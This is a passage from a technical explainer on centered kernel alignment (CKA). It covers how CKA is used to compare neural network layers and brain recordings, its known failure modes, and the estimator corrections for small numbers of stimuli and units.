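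CKA revealed a pattern in the Transformers that CCA could not. The scaling step stretches some units more than others, but this does not change CCA's scores. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% before the step to 95.6% after it, and its scores formed a checkerboard pattern. Attention sublayers, which move information between words, resembled one another, as did the sublayers that process each word separately. The same pattern appeared in networks trained from different random weights, which suggests that the scale of the units carries information about what a sublayer does.

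### Maps of whole networks

Comparing every layer with every other layer gives a grid of CKA scores, which researchers usually show as a heat map. Kornblith and colleagues used such maps to study what happens when a network gets too deep. They repeated the layers of one convolutional design two, four and eight times. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.9% for the original and 94.8%, 93.7% and 91.3% for the deeper versions. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. To check whether those layers were useful, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's responses. Classifier accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the deepest network, but kept rising with depth in the shallower ones.

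The maps also reflect a network's design, so similar layers are not necessarily redundant. A residual network (ResNet), for example, is built from blocks that each add their input to their output. Its map has a grid pattern because responses just after an addition resemble one another, while responses inside the blocks do not.

Kornblith and colleagues also compared separate networks. Wider networks were more similar to each other, and early layers approached a CKA of 1 at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, had similar early layers but different later ones, and neither set of networks was very similar to an untrained network. The study used naive CKA throughout, which is less of a concern here than in most brain studies because the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images.

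Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, made such maps for networks of many widths and depths. The largest networks had a block structure, which is a long run of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations. It shows up as a bright square on the map. The block appeared when a network was large relative to its training set, so the same design could have a block when trained on a small part of the data but not when trained on all of it. Layers outside the block were often similar across networks, but the block was different in each one.

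Inside a block, a single pattern across the stimuli carried most of the variance. The eigenvector formula from the previous section shows why this produces a bright square. Suppose one pattern carries 90% of the variance in each of two layers, and ten other patterns split the rest equally. If the layers share only the first pattern, their CKA is still 0.999.

The same three researchers traced that pattern to a small group of images in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). These images share a simple property, such as background color, and dominate the responses of every layer in the block. The images and their shared property could change from one training run to the next, which explains how the layers of a block can be so similar within one network and so different across networks. The block is also weaker evidence of redundancy than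 it first seemed, since a handful of images can produce most of the similarity.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used the maps to compare the two kinds of network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and can combine information from distant patches in its first layer, while a convolutional network starts with small neighborhoods. The transformer's layers resembled one another throughout, while those of a ResNet fell into distinct early and late groups. Roughly the lower half of the ResNet matched the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the transformer's last layers did not match any part of the ResNet well. Lu and colleagues summarize the study as finding that the networks diverge in early layers and converge in later ones, which is hard to reconcile with the poor match in the transformer's last layers.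 This study and the 2021 study of width and depth both computed HSIC in small batches with an estimator that corrects for the number of stimuli.

### Can CKA find the right model of a brain?

Neuroscientists want to decide which of several networks works most like a brain area, a harder problem than matching layers. Nobody knows the right answer for a real brain, so in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew. They scored a set of candidate networks against its responses and checked whether they could identify the right design from the scores.

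According to Avitan and Golan's summary, CKA ranked the true network highest whenever it was among the candidates. When Han and colleagues left it out, CKA did not separate convolutional networks from transformers well. Linear regression, this time evaluated on held-out data, failed to identify some of the true networks when they were among the candidates, but was somewhat less likely than CKA to rank the wrong family higher when the true network was left out. Leaving out the true network is closer to real research, because no candidate is an exact copy of the brain. Researchers then need the highest score to go at least to a network from the right family, and CKA did not do this reliably.

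The data were also much cleaner than any brain recording because the simulated brain was an artificial network with no noise, as Han and colleagues stress. Noise therefore cannot explain the failure to separate the families, but the success with the true network may not hold in noisy data.

Avitan and Golan added realistic noise in a study of how people pick the odd one out of three images. They fitted each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices by applying a linear map to the network's responses. They then used each fitted network to simulate new choices, with as much disagreement as there is between people, and refitted all 20 networks to the simulated data. Even with millions of simulated choices, the network that had produced the data fit best less than 80% of the time.

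This result concerns fitted linear maps and does not test CKA. It is still a reason to want a measure that needs no fitting, because Avitan and Golan trace many of the errors to the way fitting changes a network's representational geometry. They also cite Schütt and colleagues, who used RSA without fitting to tell brain areas apart in realistic samples of fMRI data and calcium imaging data, which records the activity of many neurons on film. Comparisons without fitting can evidently work with noisy data, but two brain areas may well differ more than two good models of the same area do, so the models may be harder to tell apart.

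### Training one network to resemble another

CKA can also be used to train networks. It is a smooth function of the responses, so one can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the score, and the two layers can have different widths. Dapello and colleagues (2022) used it to train a network to match recordings from macaque IT cortex, and reported that the network agreed better with human behavior and was more resistant to images altered to fool it.

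Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, used one network to guide another. Both networks receive the same batch of 256 stimuli. The target network then learns to reduce

loss = error on the task + Σ (1 − CKA)

where the sum runs over pairs of layers, one from each network. Only the target changes. The method uses naive linear CKA.

One target was a 50-block fully connected network, in which every unit of a layer receives input from every unit of the layer before. Nothing in this design links neighboring pixels, and the network learns to recognize objects very badly. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, its top five predictions included the correct class only 1.7% of the time. This rose to 7.5% with a trained ResNet as the guide and to 13.1% with an untrained one. The untrained ResNet itself scored 0.2%, so the improvement could not have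 come from training on the task. Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that matching the untrained ResNet's responses transferred something of its design. The target still avoided overfitting when the guide was removed after 150 training steps, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a better starting point.

An untrained guide did not always help. For a deep convolutional network without residual connections, a trained guide raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.9%, while an untrained one gave 68.2%. When a Transformer guided a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, the recurrent network's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, fell from 69.2 to 40.0 with a trained guide and to 59.6 with an untrained one.

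The follow-up, *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2025), replaces a network piece by piece. Each new part is trained to match the responses of the part it replaces, as measured by CKA, while the earlier replacements continue to adjust. Once every part has been replaced, the new network is trained on the task in the ordinary way. The last column of the table shows the new design trained on the task alone, with the same amount of computation.

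| Conversion | Score | Original | Converted with CKA | Trained without matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a fully connected network | accuracy | 69.7% | 62.1% | 40.0% |
| Vision transformer to a network that treats each patch separately | accuracy | 81.0% | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 to the shallower ResNet-18 | accuracy | 76.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-2 to a recurrent network | perplexity | 37.5 | 50.6 | 119.4 |
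| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | perplexity | 22.1 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

The last conversion did not work well at first because naive CKA between the trained blocks of GPT-2 Large and the random, untrained blocks of GPT-2 Small was already 0.98, which left almost no room for improvement. Subramaniam and colleagues found that comparing each stimulus with itself inflated the score, so they switched to stimulus-corrected CKA for this conversion. In the other conversions, the correction made no difference or did harm. A biased score can therefore still be a useful training signal if it has room to rise, but its value is a poor measure of how similar two networks are.

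The gains did not require CKA either. Subramaniam and colleagues repeated every conversion with a measure of whether two networks give each stimulus the same nearest neighbors, and the results were close. The fully connected network reached 60.3% accuracy with this measure and 62.1% with CKA, while the recurrent network had a perplexity of 47.4 with this measure and 50.6 with CKA.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

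Fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task, can make a language model worse at things it could do before. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and learns from which ones were right. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning did less damage to older abilities.

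A model's scores on older tasks can fall for superficial reasons, such as learning a new answer format. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also compared the models' internal responses to random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task. Among models with similar accuracy on the new task, CKA similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

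These two numbers are CKNNA scores, although the figure caption labels them CKA. CKNNA is a variant of CKA that sums only over pairs of stimuli that are close neighbors in both models. It is more sensitive than CKA to local rearrangements, and its values can't be converted into CKA values. The definition used here starts from ordinary centered kernel matrices, without the correction for few stimuli.

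The comparison adds evidence that supervised fine-tuning reorganized the model more deeply, but it does not explain the forgetting. In a small test network, the shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting. Simple distances between old and new internal responses accounted for 52% to 55%. Shenfeld and colleagues did not report how much of the variance CKNNA accounted for.

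### Comparing text with images and proteins

CKA can compare systems that receive different kinds of input, as long as the inputs come in pairs. Researchers use these comparisons to test the claim that large models trained on different data converge on similar representations. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, used them to find out which of a language model's many internal responses best captures the meaning of a text.

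In one study, researchers gave the language model Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 images and asked it to imagine each scene. They showed the images to DINOv2, a vision network trained without captions. A high CKA between the two models means that captions the language model represents similarly belong to images the vision network represents similarly.

A language model produces a separate set of responses for every token, and a researcher has to reduce these to one row per caption before computing CKA. Averaging over the 128 generated tokens gave a CKA of 0.41. The best single token gave 0.29, and averaging over the prompt tokens gave 0.18, even though the prompt contained the whole caption. The average over generated tokens was also better at retrieving images that the vision network represents similarly. Wang and colleagues found that mixing responses from different parts of the generated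 text also helped when they compared descriptions of proteins with a model of protein structure, or attempts at science and mathematics problems with the correct solutions. Averaging over the network's layers was no better than using the best single layer. They connect this to the redundancy across layers that Nguyen and colleagues had found.

Researchers also used CKA to track the model as it generated text. The score rose and fell in a regular pattern as the text moved from a generic opening to the details of the scene. Inserting the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer made the score jump, although the phrase contains no information about the image. The pattern disappeared when a second language model read the same text, so it depends on how a model processes its own words.

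All these scores use stimulus-corrected CKA. With naive CKA, adding random noise to the language model's responses raised the score, although noise can't make captions and images more similar. The corrected score did not have this problem, and it fell to the level of unrelated data when Wang and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images. Counting shared nearest neighbors gave the same overall results, but Wang and colleagues preferred CKA because the neighbor counts were noisier in small samples and depended on how many neighbors they chose to count.

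## What a CKA value does and does not show

With unlimited stimuli, recordings from every unit and no noise, a CKA score would describe the two systems without depending on the sample. Even then, it would measure something narrower than the word "similarity" suggests.

### High-variance directions dominate

In its eigenvalue form, CKA compares each pattern across the stimuli in one system with each pattern in the other, and weights their overlap by the product of their variances. If both systems have the same pattern with the same variance, its contribution is proportional to the square of that variance. A shared pattern with a tenth of another's variance therefore counts for a hundredth as much.

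Weak patterns can add up to a lot of variance and still barely affect the score. Suppose X has one pattern with a variance of 1 and 100 more with a variance of 0.01 each, so that the weak patterns carry half of the total. Y has only the strong pattern. Then

CKA = 1 / √(1² + 100 × 0.01²) = 1 / √1.01 = 0.995

A linear regression that predicts X from Y explains only 50% of the variance.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same effect in the last layer of BERT, a language model. They deleted the layer's principal components, which are its directions of variation, starting with those of lowest variance, and compared what was left with the original layer after each deletion. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random weights. They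 also trained a simple classifier on the remaining components to judge whether a sentence expressed a positive or negative opinion. The classifier was 80% accurate on the full layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
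| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one set of responses to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains. Like CKA, it is unaffected by rotations, but it gives low-variance directions more weight than CKA does.

This weighting can also affect conclusions about the brain. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, analyzed fMRI recordings of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. They divided the cortex into parcels and used RSA to measure how similarly each parcel arranged the images in different people, then repeated the analysis with stimulus-corrected linear CKA. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across parcels, but compared with RSA, CKA raised the alignment of lateral occipitotemporal cortex,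 a higher visual region near areas that respond to bodies and movement, and lowered that of early visual cortex.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla attribute the shift to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components, which are often stronger in higher visual areas. Another of their analyses supports this by showing that, in the lateral region, the main pattern participants shared separated images containing people or animals from the rest. Removing that pattern reduced RSA alignment between participants by 30.4%, whereas removing the main pattern in early visual cortex reduced alignment there by only 8.0%. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because RSA and CKA also differ in how they center the data. Neither method gives the one correct ranking of the two regions. CKA suits a researcher asking whether people share a region's main division of the images, but not one who cares about fine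 detail.

### What a high score can leave out

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, asked how high a similarity score must be before artificial data contain the same task information as a brain recording. For each of five sets of monkey recordings, they started with random noise of the same size as the recording and adjusted it step by step to raise its score. As the score rose, they trained classifiers to read task information, such as the direction of a monkey's reach or the category of an object, from the artificial data.

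In one task, the monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of a stimulus while researchers recorded from the brain's frontal eye field. Even when CKA was close to 1, a classifier was less accurate at identifying the required feature from the artificial data than from the recording. Linear regression without held-out data had the same problem.

Cloos and colleagues found no threshold for a good score that held across measures or datasets. They noted the score at which the artificial data had gained most of the task information in the recording. For one recording from prefrontal cortex, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With a version of Procrustes that uses angles, a score above 0.5 was enough for that recording, but data from the frontal eye field required a score above 0.8.

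The order in which the artificial data acquired the recording's components helps to explain this. Optimizing any of the measures brought in the strongest component first. Optimizing Procrustes brought in a weaker second component early, while optimizing CKA did so only when the score was already high. A calculation with two patterns shows why. If the second has a tenth of the variance of the first, data that lack the second entirely still score 0.995 on CKA, compared with 0.805 on angular Procrustes. Part of this gap comes from the use of angles, but CKA converted to an angle in the same way is still 0.937.

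For one dataset, Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees both a good Procrustes fit and good prediction by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. These results are compatible because the CKA may have to be very close to 1. With 100 weak patterns, half of the variance could be missing at a CKA of 0.995.

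The artificial data are also a harsh test. Optimizing data for a high CKA does little to favor weak patterns, whereas training a network on the monkey's task may well produce them if the task requires them. The experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee that task information is present, but not how often trained networks with high scores lack it.

### Moving a group of points

A low score can be just as misleading about what a network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, start with a centered response matrix and make a copy of it. In the copy, they leave the responses to a fraction ρ of the stimuli where they are, and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

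ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean response to the unmoved stimuli‖² / (mean of ‖response‖² over all stimuli) × √(effective dimensionality)

The effective dimensionality is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the original kernel matrix. It is k when k directions have equal variance and close to 1 when one direction has nearly all the variance.

The formula follows because high-variance directions dominate CKA. The shift adds a pattern that has one value for the moved stimuli and another for the unmoved ones. The variance of this pattern grows with c², so it eventually outweighs everything else in the copy. CKA then depends only on how strongly the original responses already separated the two groups, regardless of the direction of the shift.

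A single outlier can bring CKA close to zero even when two systems respond identically to every other image. Suppose both systems start with the same responses to 10,000 images, with an effective dimensionality of 9. If the response to one image, initially of typical length, moves far enough from the rest in one system, CKA falls to about 0.0003.

The shift need not affect what the network computes. If the weights of the next layer are perpendicular to the direction of the shift, that layer's weighted sums stay the same. A linear classifier also assigns the same labels if no point crosses one of its boundaries.

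Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centers 1.1 units apart, and moved one cube away in a random direction. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, and the cubes remained separable, but linear CKA fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11. RBF CKA also fell below 0.2, except with a bandwidth so narrow that it had done poorly in the layer-matching test.

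It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. Two points in the same cube are about 13 units apart on average, and the largest shift was 50 units. Two clouds that had been almost on top of each other ended up far apart, so the overall arrangement changed a great deal, and CKA correctly reflected that. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the two sets of responses support different classifications.

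The next test used a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues moved the last hidden layer's responses to one class of images without crossing the boundaries of a linear classifier. CKA between the original and moved responses quickly fell to about 0, though the same classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the response to a single image also lowered CKA, but the distance had to be much larger.

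They then trained the network to change its map of CKA scores between layers while keeping its outputs the same. The table shows its accuracy after each kind of training.

| Goal | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Raise CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Raise CKA between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Lower CKA between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

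They even made the map resemble a Christmas tree, in a network with 85.5% accuracy. In wide residual networks, they removed the block structure that earlier researchers had studied. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the normal width and rose from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times the normal width. In one of the altered CIFAR-10 networks, training had moved a group of images from a single class away from the rest. This is the kind of shift the theorem describes, although the training objective did not require it.

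When Csiszárik and colleagues trained a layer to join two networks, the combined network got better at its task while CKA between the joined responses fell, although they had not tried to make CKA and performance diverge.

Davari and colleagues write that they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA, since many applications may never involve such shifts. They are most concerned about comparisons between models whose training is unknown or inconsistent, such as models downloaded from the internet. But outlying groups also arise in ordinary training, such as the few images that cause the block structure. A researcher can check for them with little computation by recomputing CKA without the stimuli that have the largest responses.

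### CKA as agreement between decoders

The decoding result of Harvey and colleagues gives CKA a more positive interpretation, as the average agreement between linear decoders that approximate the same random targets from the two systems. Write the targets for one task as a list z, with one value per stimulus. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that make the dot product of output and target as large as possible, minus a penalty for the sum of squared weights. The best output from X is then proportional to XX′z, and the best output from Y to YY′z. Their agreement, measured by the dot product, is proportional to

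z′XX′YY′z

If the targets z are random, with unit variance and no correlation between stimuli, the average of zz′ is the identity matrix. The average agreement between the two systems is then proportional to trace(XX′YY′), the numerator of linear CKA. Dividing it by the geometric mean of the two systems' average agreements with themselves gives linear CKA exactly.

In the four-stimulus example, the decoders for X and Y give the same output when the task is to separate stimuli 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. If the task is instead to separate 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, the decoder for X succeeds, but the decoder for Y outputs zero for every stimulus because Y's only unit has no information about that division. The CKA of 0.707 summarizes agreement over all possible tasks, including these two.

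The interpretation depends on three assumptions:

- **The decoders are linear.** Information that takes a nonlinear readout to extract does not count.
- **Large weights are costly, and nothing else is.** Apart from the scale of the output, these decoders are what ridge regression gives when the penalty is extremely large, so they rely on the strongest patterns.
- **The targets are uncorrelated across stimuli.** Real tasks are seldom like this. A task such as telling animals from vehicles gives the same target to many similar images. The theory can handle correlated targets, but the result is then a different, weighted measure.

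An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Harvey and colleagues show how to calculate the agreement for the best and worst possible tasks from the eigenvalues of (XX′YY′ + YY′XX′)/2. In the four-stimulus example, there is no agreement on the worst task. Differences like this explain how Cloos and colleagues' artificial data could have a CKA near 1 and still lack information about which feature the monkey should attend to.

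Researchers interested in a particular task can compare decoders for that task directly. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, did this with recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques that viewed 3,200 images of objects. For each pair of object categories, they fitted a linear classifier to each monkey and each network, and measured how strongly it favored one category over the other for each image. They then correlated these values between systems and corrected for noise. The correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys, but averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the monkeys less well. Two monkeys are a small sample, but the method measures similarity in how systems distinguish object categories, which CKA would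 combine with many other kinds of similarity.

### How the units are organized

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, object that CKA ignores how stimulus encoding is distributed across a population's units. They treat each unit as a point positioned by its responses to the stimuli, whereas the usual approach treats each stimulus as a point in a space of units. They call the cloud of points the encoding manifold. In the mouse retina, the cloud forms separate clusters that match known cell types, while in V1 it is continuous. To compare two clouds, they use the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one cloud can match those within the other.

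They trained small convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits. Half of the networks had an extra training goal that pushed units to specialize in single digits, which broke the continuous cloud into clusters. Both groups recognized about 98.5% of the digits. The first four rows of the table give the similarity to ordinary networks, averaged over 20 training runs per group.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized units |
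|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. Bertram and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings from the mouse retina and several visual areas of the mouse cortex. They selected some groups of neurons spread across the whole cloud and others from a few clusters. CKA with the full population was close to its maximum for both kinds of group in nearly every dataset. It also stayed high for random samples of about 5% of the neurons.

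CKA can miss such differences because rotation doesn't change it, yet rotation can turn specialized units into units that respond to a mixture of digits. The drop in Gromov–Wasserstein similarity is also unsurprising, because the additional training goal directly affected how the units were organized. The experiment still shows that two networks can reach the same accuracy and the same CKA with very different units, and that they may then behave differently on unfamiliar images. However, the difference on blurred digits was only 3.6 percentage points, and the additional goal might have caused it in some way other than through clustering.

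Bertram and colleagues say that their results limit the claims CKA can support but do not invalidate the measure. A high score is evidence that similar information is available to a linear readout, but not that two networks, or a network and a brain, use the same internal mechanism.

### Does CKA track behavior?

Researchers deliberately built several of these examples to be difficult. A fairer test is whether CKA predicts differences in behavior across many ordinary networks. Ding and colleagues collected network representations that differed in random starting weights, layer depth or number of deleted components. They used the representation with the highest accuracy as a reference, ranked the others by their distance from it and by their difference from it in accuracy, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. Their benchmarks contain 30,480 examples in total.

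CKA and CCA did poorly on the tests of layer depth and deleted components, while Procrustes did consistently well. In another set of tests, similarity on familiar data sometimes predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data, but in one group of these tests none of the measures did better than chance.

The same study also contains evidence in CKA's favor. Ding and colleagues compared copies of BERT that were trained from different random weights but make highly correlated predictions. By projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one copy was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did not have this problem and could distinguish layer 7 of the other copy from layers 4 and 10 of the first. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* summarizes the results as showing that CKA and Procrustes follow behavior more closely than CCA does.

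*ReSi* (2024) is a broader benchmark, with six tests of 24 similarity measures on networks that process language, images or graphs (data about connected objects). Some of the tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. According to the survey, no measure was consistently better than the others. The benchmark did not vary the data preprocessing or each measure's settings, so some measures might do better with more careful use.

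In CKA's defense, it was never meant to predict accuracy. Ding and colleagues expect only moderate correlations, because a similarity measure has to reflect every important way networks differ, while each test measures only one kind of behavior. The evidence against CCA is at least as strong as that against CKA. But Procrustes is just as easy to compute, also ignores rotations and did better in several of these tests, so there is a good case for reporting it alongside CKA.

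### Interpreting high values, low values and differences

A high CKA shows that two systems, X and Y, share their strongest patterns in roughly the same proportions. For a weaker pattern in X, let s be its squared eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the squared eigenvalues in X. If Y lacks the pattern completely, CKA cannot exceed √(1 − s), because at best Y matches everything else in X. A score above this limit therefore proves that Y contains at least some of the pattern.

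If s is 0.3, this threshold is 0.84, which a good model might exceed. For one of the 100 weak patterns in the first example, s is about 0.0001 and the threshold is 0.99995, so we could hardly ever tell from a realistic score whether Y has that pattern. Task information can lie in a strong pattern in one recording and a weak one in another, which may be why Cloos and colleagues found no common threshold for a good score.

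A low CKA means that neither system is just a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other, but it does not show that either system lacks information. In the four-stimulus example, tripling X2 lowered CKA to 0.110, although X still contained an exact copy of Y's only unit. Stretching X2 further can bring CKA arbitrarily close to 0. *Contravariance Theory* gives a general result in which ridge regression predicts perfectly while CKA approaches zero. Testing regression on held-out stimuli can help show whether the patterns themselves differ or only their variances.

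A difference between two CKA values is meaningful only if both come from the same version of CKA. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that the kernel, the HSIC estimator and the choice between a cosine and an angle all change the result on identical data. The size of a difference is also hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. Even in a simple case, where a brain area has 100 equally strong patterns and a model has some of them at equal strength, the same increase in CKA can require different numbers of additional patterns. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 11 more, and going from 0.9 to 1 takes 19.

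A model that contains more of a brain area's information can have a lower CKA with it than a model that contains less. Suppose a brain area has the responses of X in the first example, with one strong pattern and 100 weak ones. A model with only the strong pattern has a CKA of 0.995 with the brain area. A model with all 101 patterns at equal strength has a CKA of 0.198, though a linear regression on its units would predict the brain area's responses perfectly.

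## Bias from few stimuli and few units

Those scores have no sampling error. In real data, having too few stimuli raises naive CKA and having too few units lowers it, and correcting one bias does not correct the other.

### Why unrelated data can score 0.91

Take m stimuli and fill two response matrices with independent random numbers of mean 0 and variance 1, with p units in X and q units in Y. The systems have nothing in common, so the true CKA is 0. By a formula that Chun and colleagues discuss, naive CKA is nevertheless about

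1 / √( (1 + m/p)(1 + m/q) )

when all three numbers are large. With 100 stimuli and 1,000 units on each side, this is 1/1.1, or 0.91.

The similarity comes entirely from the diagonals of the kernel matrices, where each stimulus is compared with itself. Each diagonal entry of XX′ is a sum of 1,000 squares and comes to about 1,000. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of 1,000 products with random signs, so its typical size is only 32, the square root of 1,000. Both kernel matrices are therefore close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and any two such matrices look alike. In the numerator of CKA, the 100 diagonal positions contribute about a million each, for a total of 100 million, while the other products average out to zero. The denominator is about 110 million, the sum of the squared entries of each kernel matrix, and 100 million of that also comes from the diagonal. CKA is therefore about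 0.91.

More stimuli reduce the bias because the number of diagonal entries grows with m, while the number of off-diagonal entries grows with m². With 1,000 independent units on each side, naive CKA for unrelated data doesn't fall to 0.1 until there are 9,000 stimuli.

Naive CKA is also inflated when the systems are similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* considers a case in which each unit in X has a correlation of r with one partner in Y and is unrelated to all the other units. The true CKA is r². If the number of stimuli stays fixed while the number of units grows, naive CKA approaches 1 for any value of r. For r = 0.5, the true CKA is 0.25, but 100 stimuli and 1,000 units give a naive score of about 0.93. This is only 0.02 higher than the naive score for unrelated data, whereas the true difference is 0.25.

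### The correction for few stimuli

The true HSIC is an average over pairs of stimuli drawn independently of each other, so an estimate should use only pairs of different stimuli. Deleting the diagonal of the centered kernel matrices is not quite enough, because centering has already mixed the diagonal entries into the rest. Song and colleagues solved this in 2012 by starting from the uncentered kernel matrices and setting their diagonals to zero. Call the results K̃ and L̃. Their estimator is

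HSICₛ(K, L) = [ Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ − 2/(m − 2) · Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ + AB / ((m − 1)(m − 2)) ] / (m(m − 3))

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the sums of row i in K̃ and L̃, and A and B are the sums of all their entries. The first term compares the similarities of different stimuli, and the other two do the work of centering. The formula needs at least four stimuli. Averaged over random samples of stimuli, it equals the true HSIC for the units that the researcher measured.

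Stimulus-corrected CKA uses this estimator for all three HSIC terms. In the earlier four-stimulus example, the expression in square brackets equals 5.33 for X with Y and 10.67 for each system with itself, so the score is 0.5, compared with 0.707 for naive CKA. Unlike naive CKA, the corrected score can be negative. For unrelated data it scatters around 0, so small negative values are expected.

### Random and shuffled controls in brain data

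Brain imaging is prone to this bias because it usually yields many voxels and few stimuli. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested how much the bias matters. They compared the layers of two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. The fMRI data covered 720 images, with about 1,000 voxels in V1 for each of three participants. The MEG data, which measure the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, covered 1,854 images and 39 sensors near the back of the head, again for three participants.

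They ran each comparison three times: with the real data, with random numbers in a matrix of the same size, and with the rows of the brain data shuffled. Shuffling keeps every response but pairs it with the wrong image, so any similarity that remains can't depend on how the brain responded to particular images.

Naive CKA gave high scores to the random numbers. Its scores for shuffled brain data also rose from layer to layer, much as they did for the real data. For fMRI, the correct order scored slightly higher than the shuffled order, and for MEG there was no difference. A researcher without the shuffled control could easily have concluded that both networks matched both kinds of recording. Stimulus-corrected CKA was about zero for both controls and for the MEG data, and small but positive for fMRI in the correct order.

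Corrected CKA also reproduced the familiar finding that early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later ones. It found no similarity to the network in an area of the left hemisphere that responds to scenes, where naive CKA barely changed no matter how many rows Murphy and colleagues shuffled. They also found no match for MEG, but they tried only one way of cleaning the MEG data and expect that less noisy data might reveal one, so this result does not show that the networks process images differently from the brain.

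Shuffled brain data and random numbers received different naive scores, and Murphy and colleagues suggest that naive CKA responds to a general pattern typical of brain recordings. There is a simpler explanation. Averaged over all possible shuffles, naive linear CKA is exactly

√(d₁d₂) / (m − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensionalities of the two observed response matrices. This follows because, across all shuffles, each stimulus in X meets each stimulus in Y equally often, and the averaged kernel matrix of Y becomes a multiple of the centering matrix H. Shuffling does not change either dimensionality. Voxels that respond alike have a lower effective dimensionality than independent random numbers, so shuffled fMRI data should score lower than random numbers even if there is nothing special about brain responses.

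### Why few units lower the score

When the true CKA is above 0, the stimulus-corrected score still depends on the number of units. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the correction makes CKA insensitive to the number of units because random matrices of every width scored zero. Chun and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the random-data formula goes to 0 as the number of stimuli grows, for any number of units, so it describes a problem of too few stimuli.

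The reason lies in the denominator. HSIC of X with itself adds up squared covariances over all pairs of units, including each unit paired with itself. Suppose every unit has variance 1. A unit's squared covariance with itself is then 1. For two different units from a very large population, the squared covariance averages 1/g₁, where g₁ is the effective dimensionality of that population. In a sample of p units, one pair in p is a unit with itself, so the average over all pairs is

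1/p + (1 − 1/p)/g₁ = (1/g₁) × (1 + (g₁ − 1)/p)

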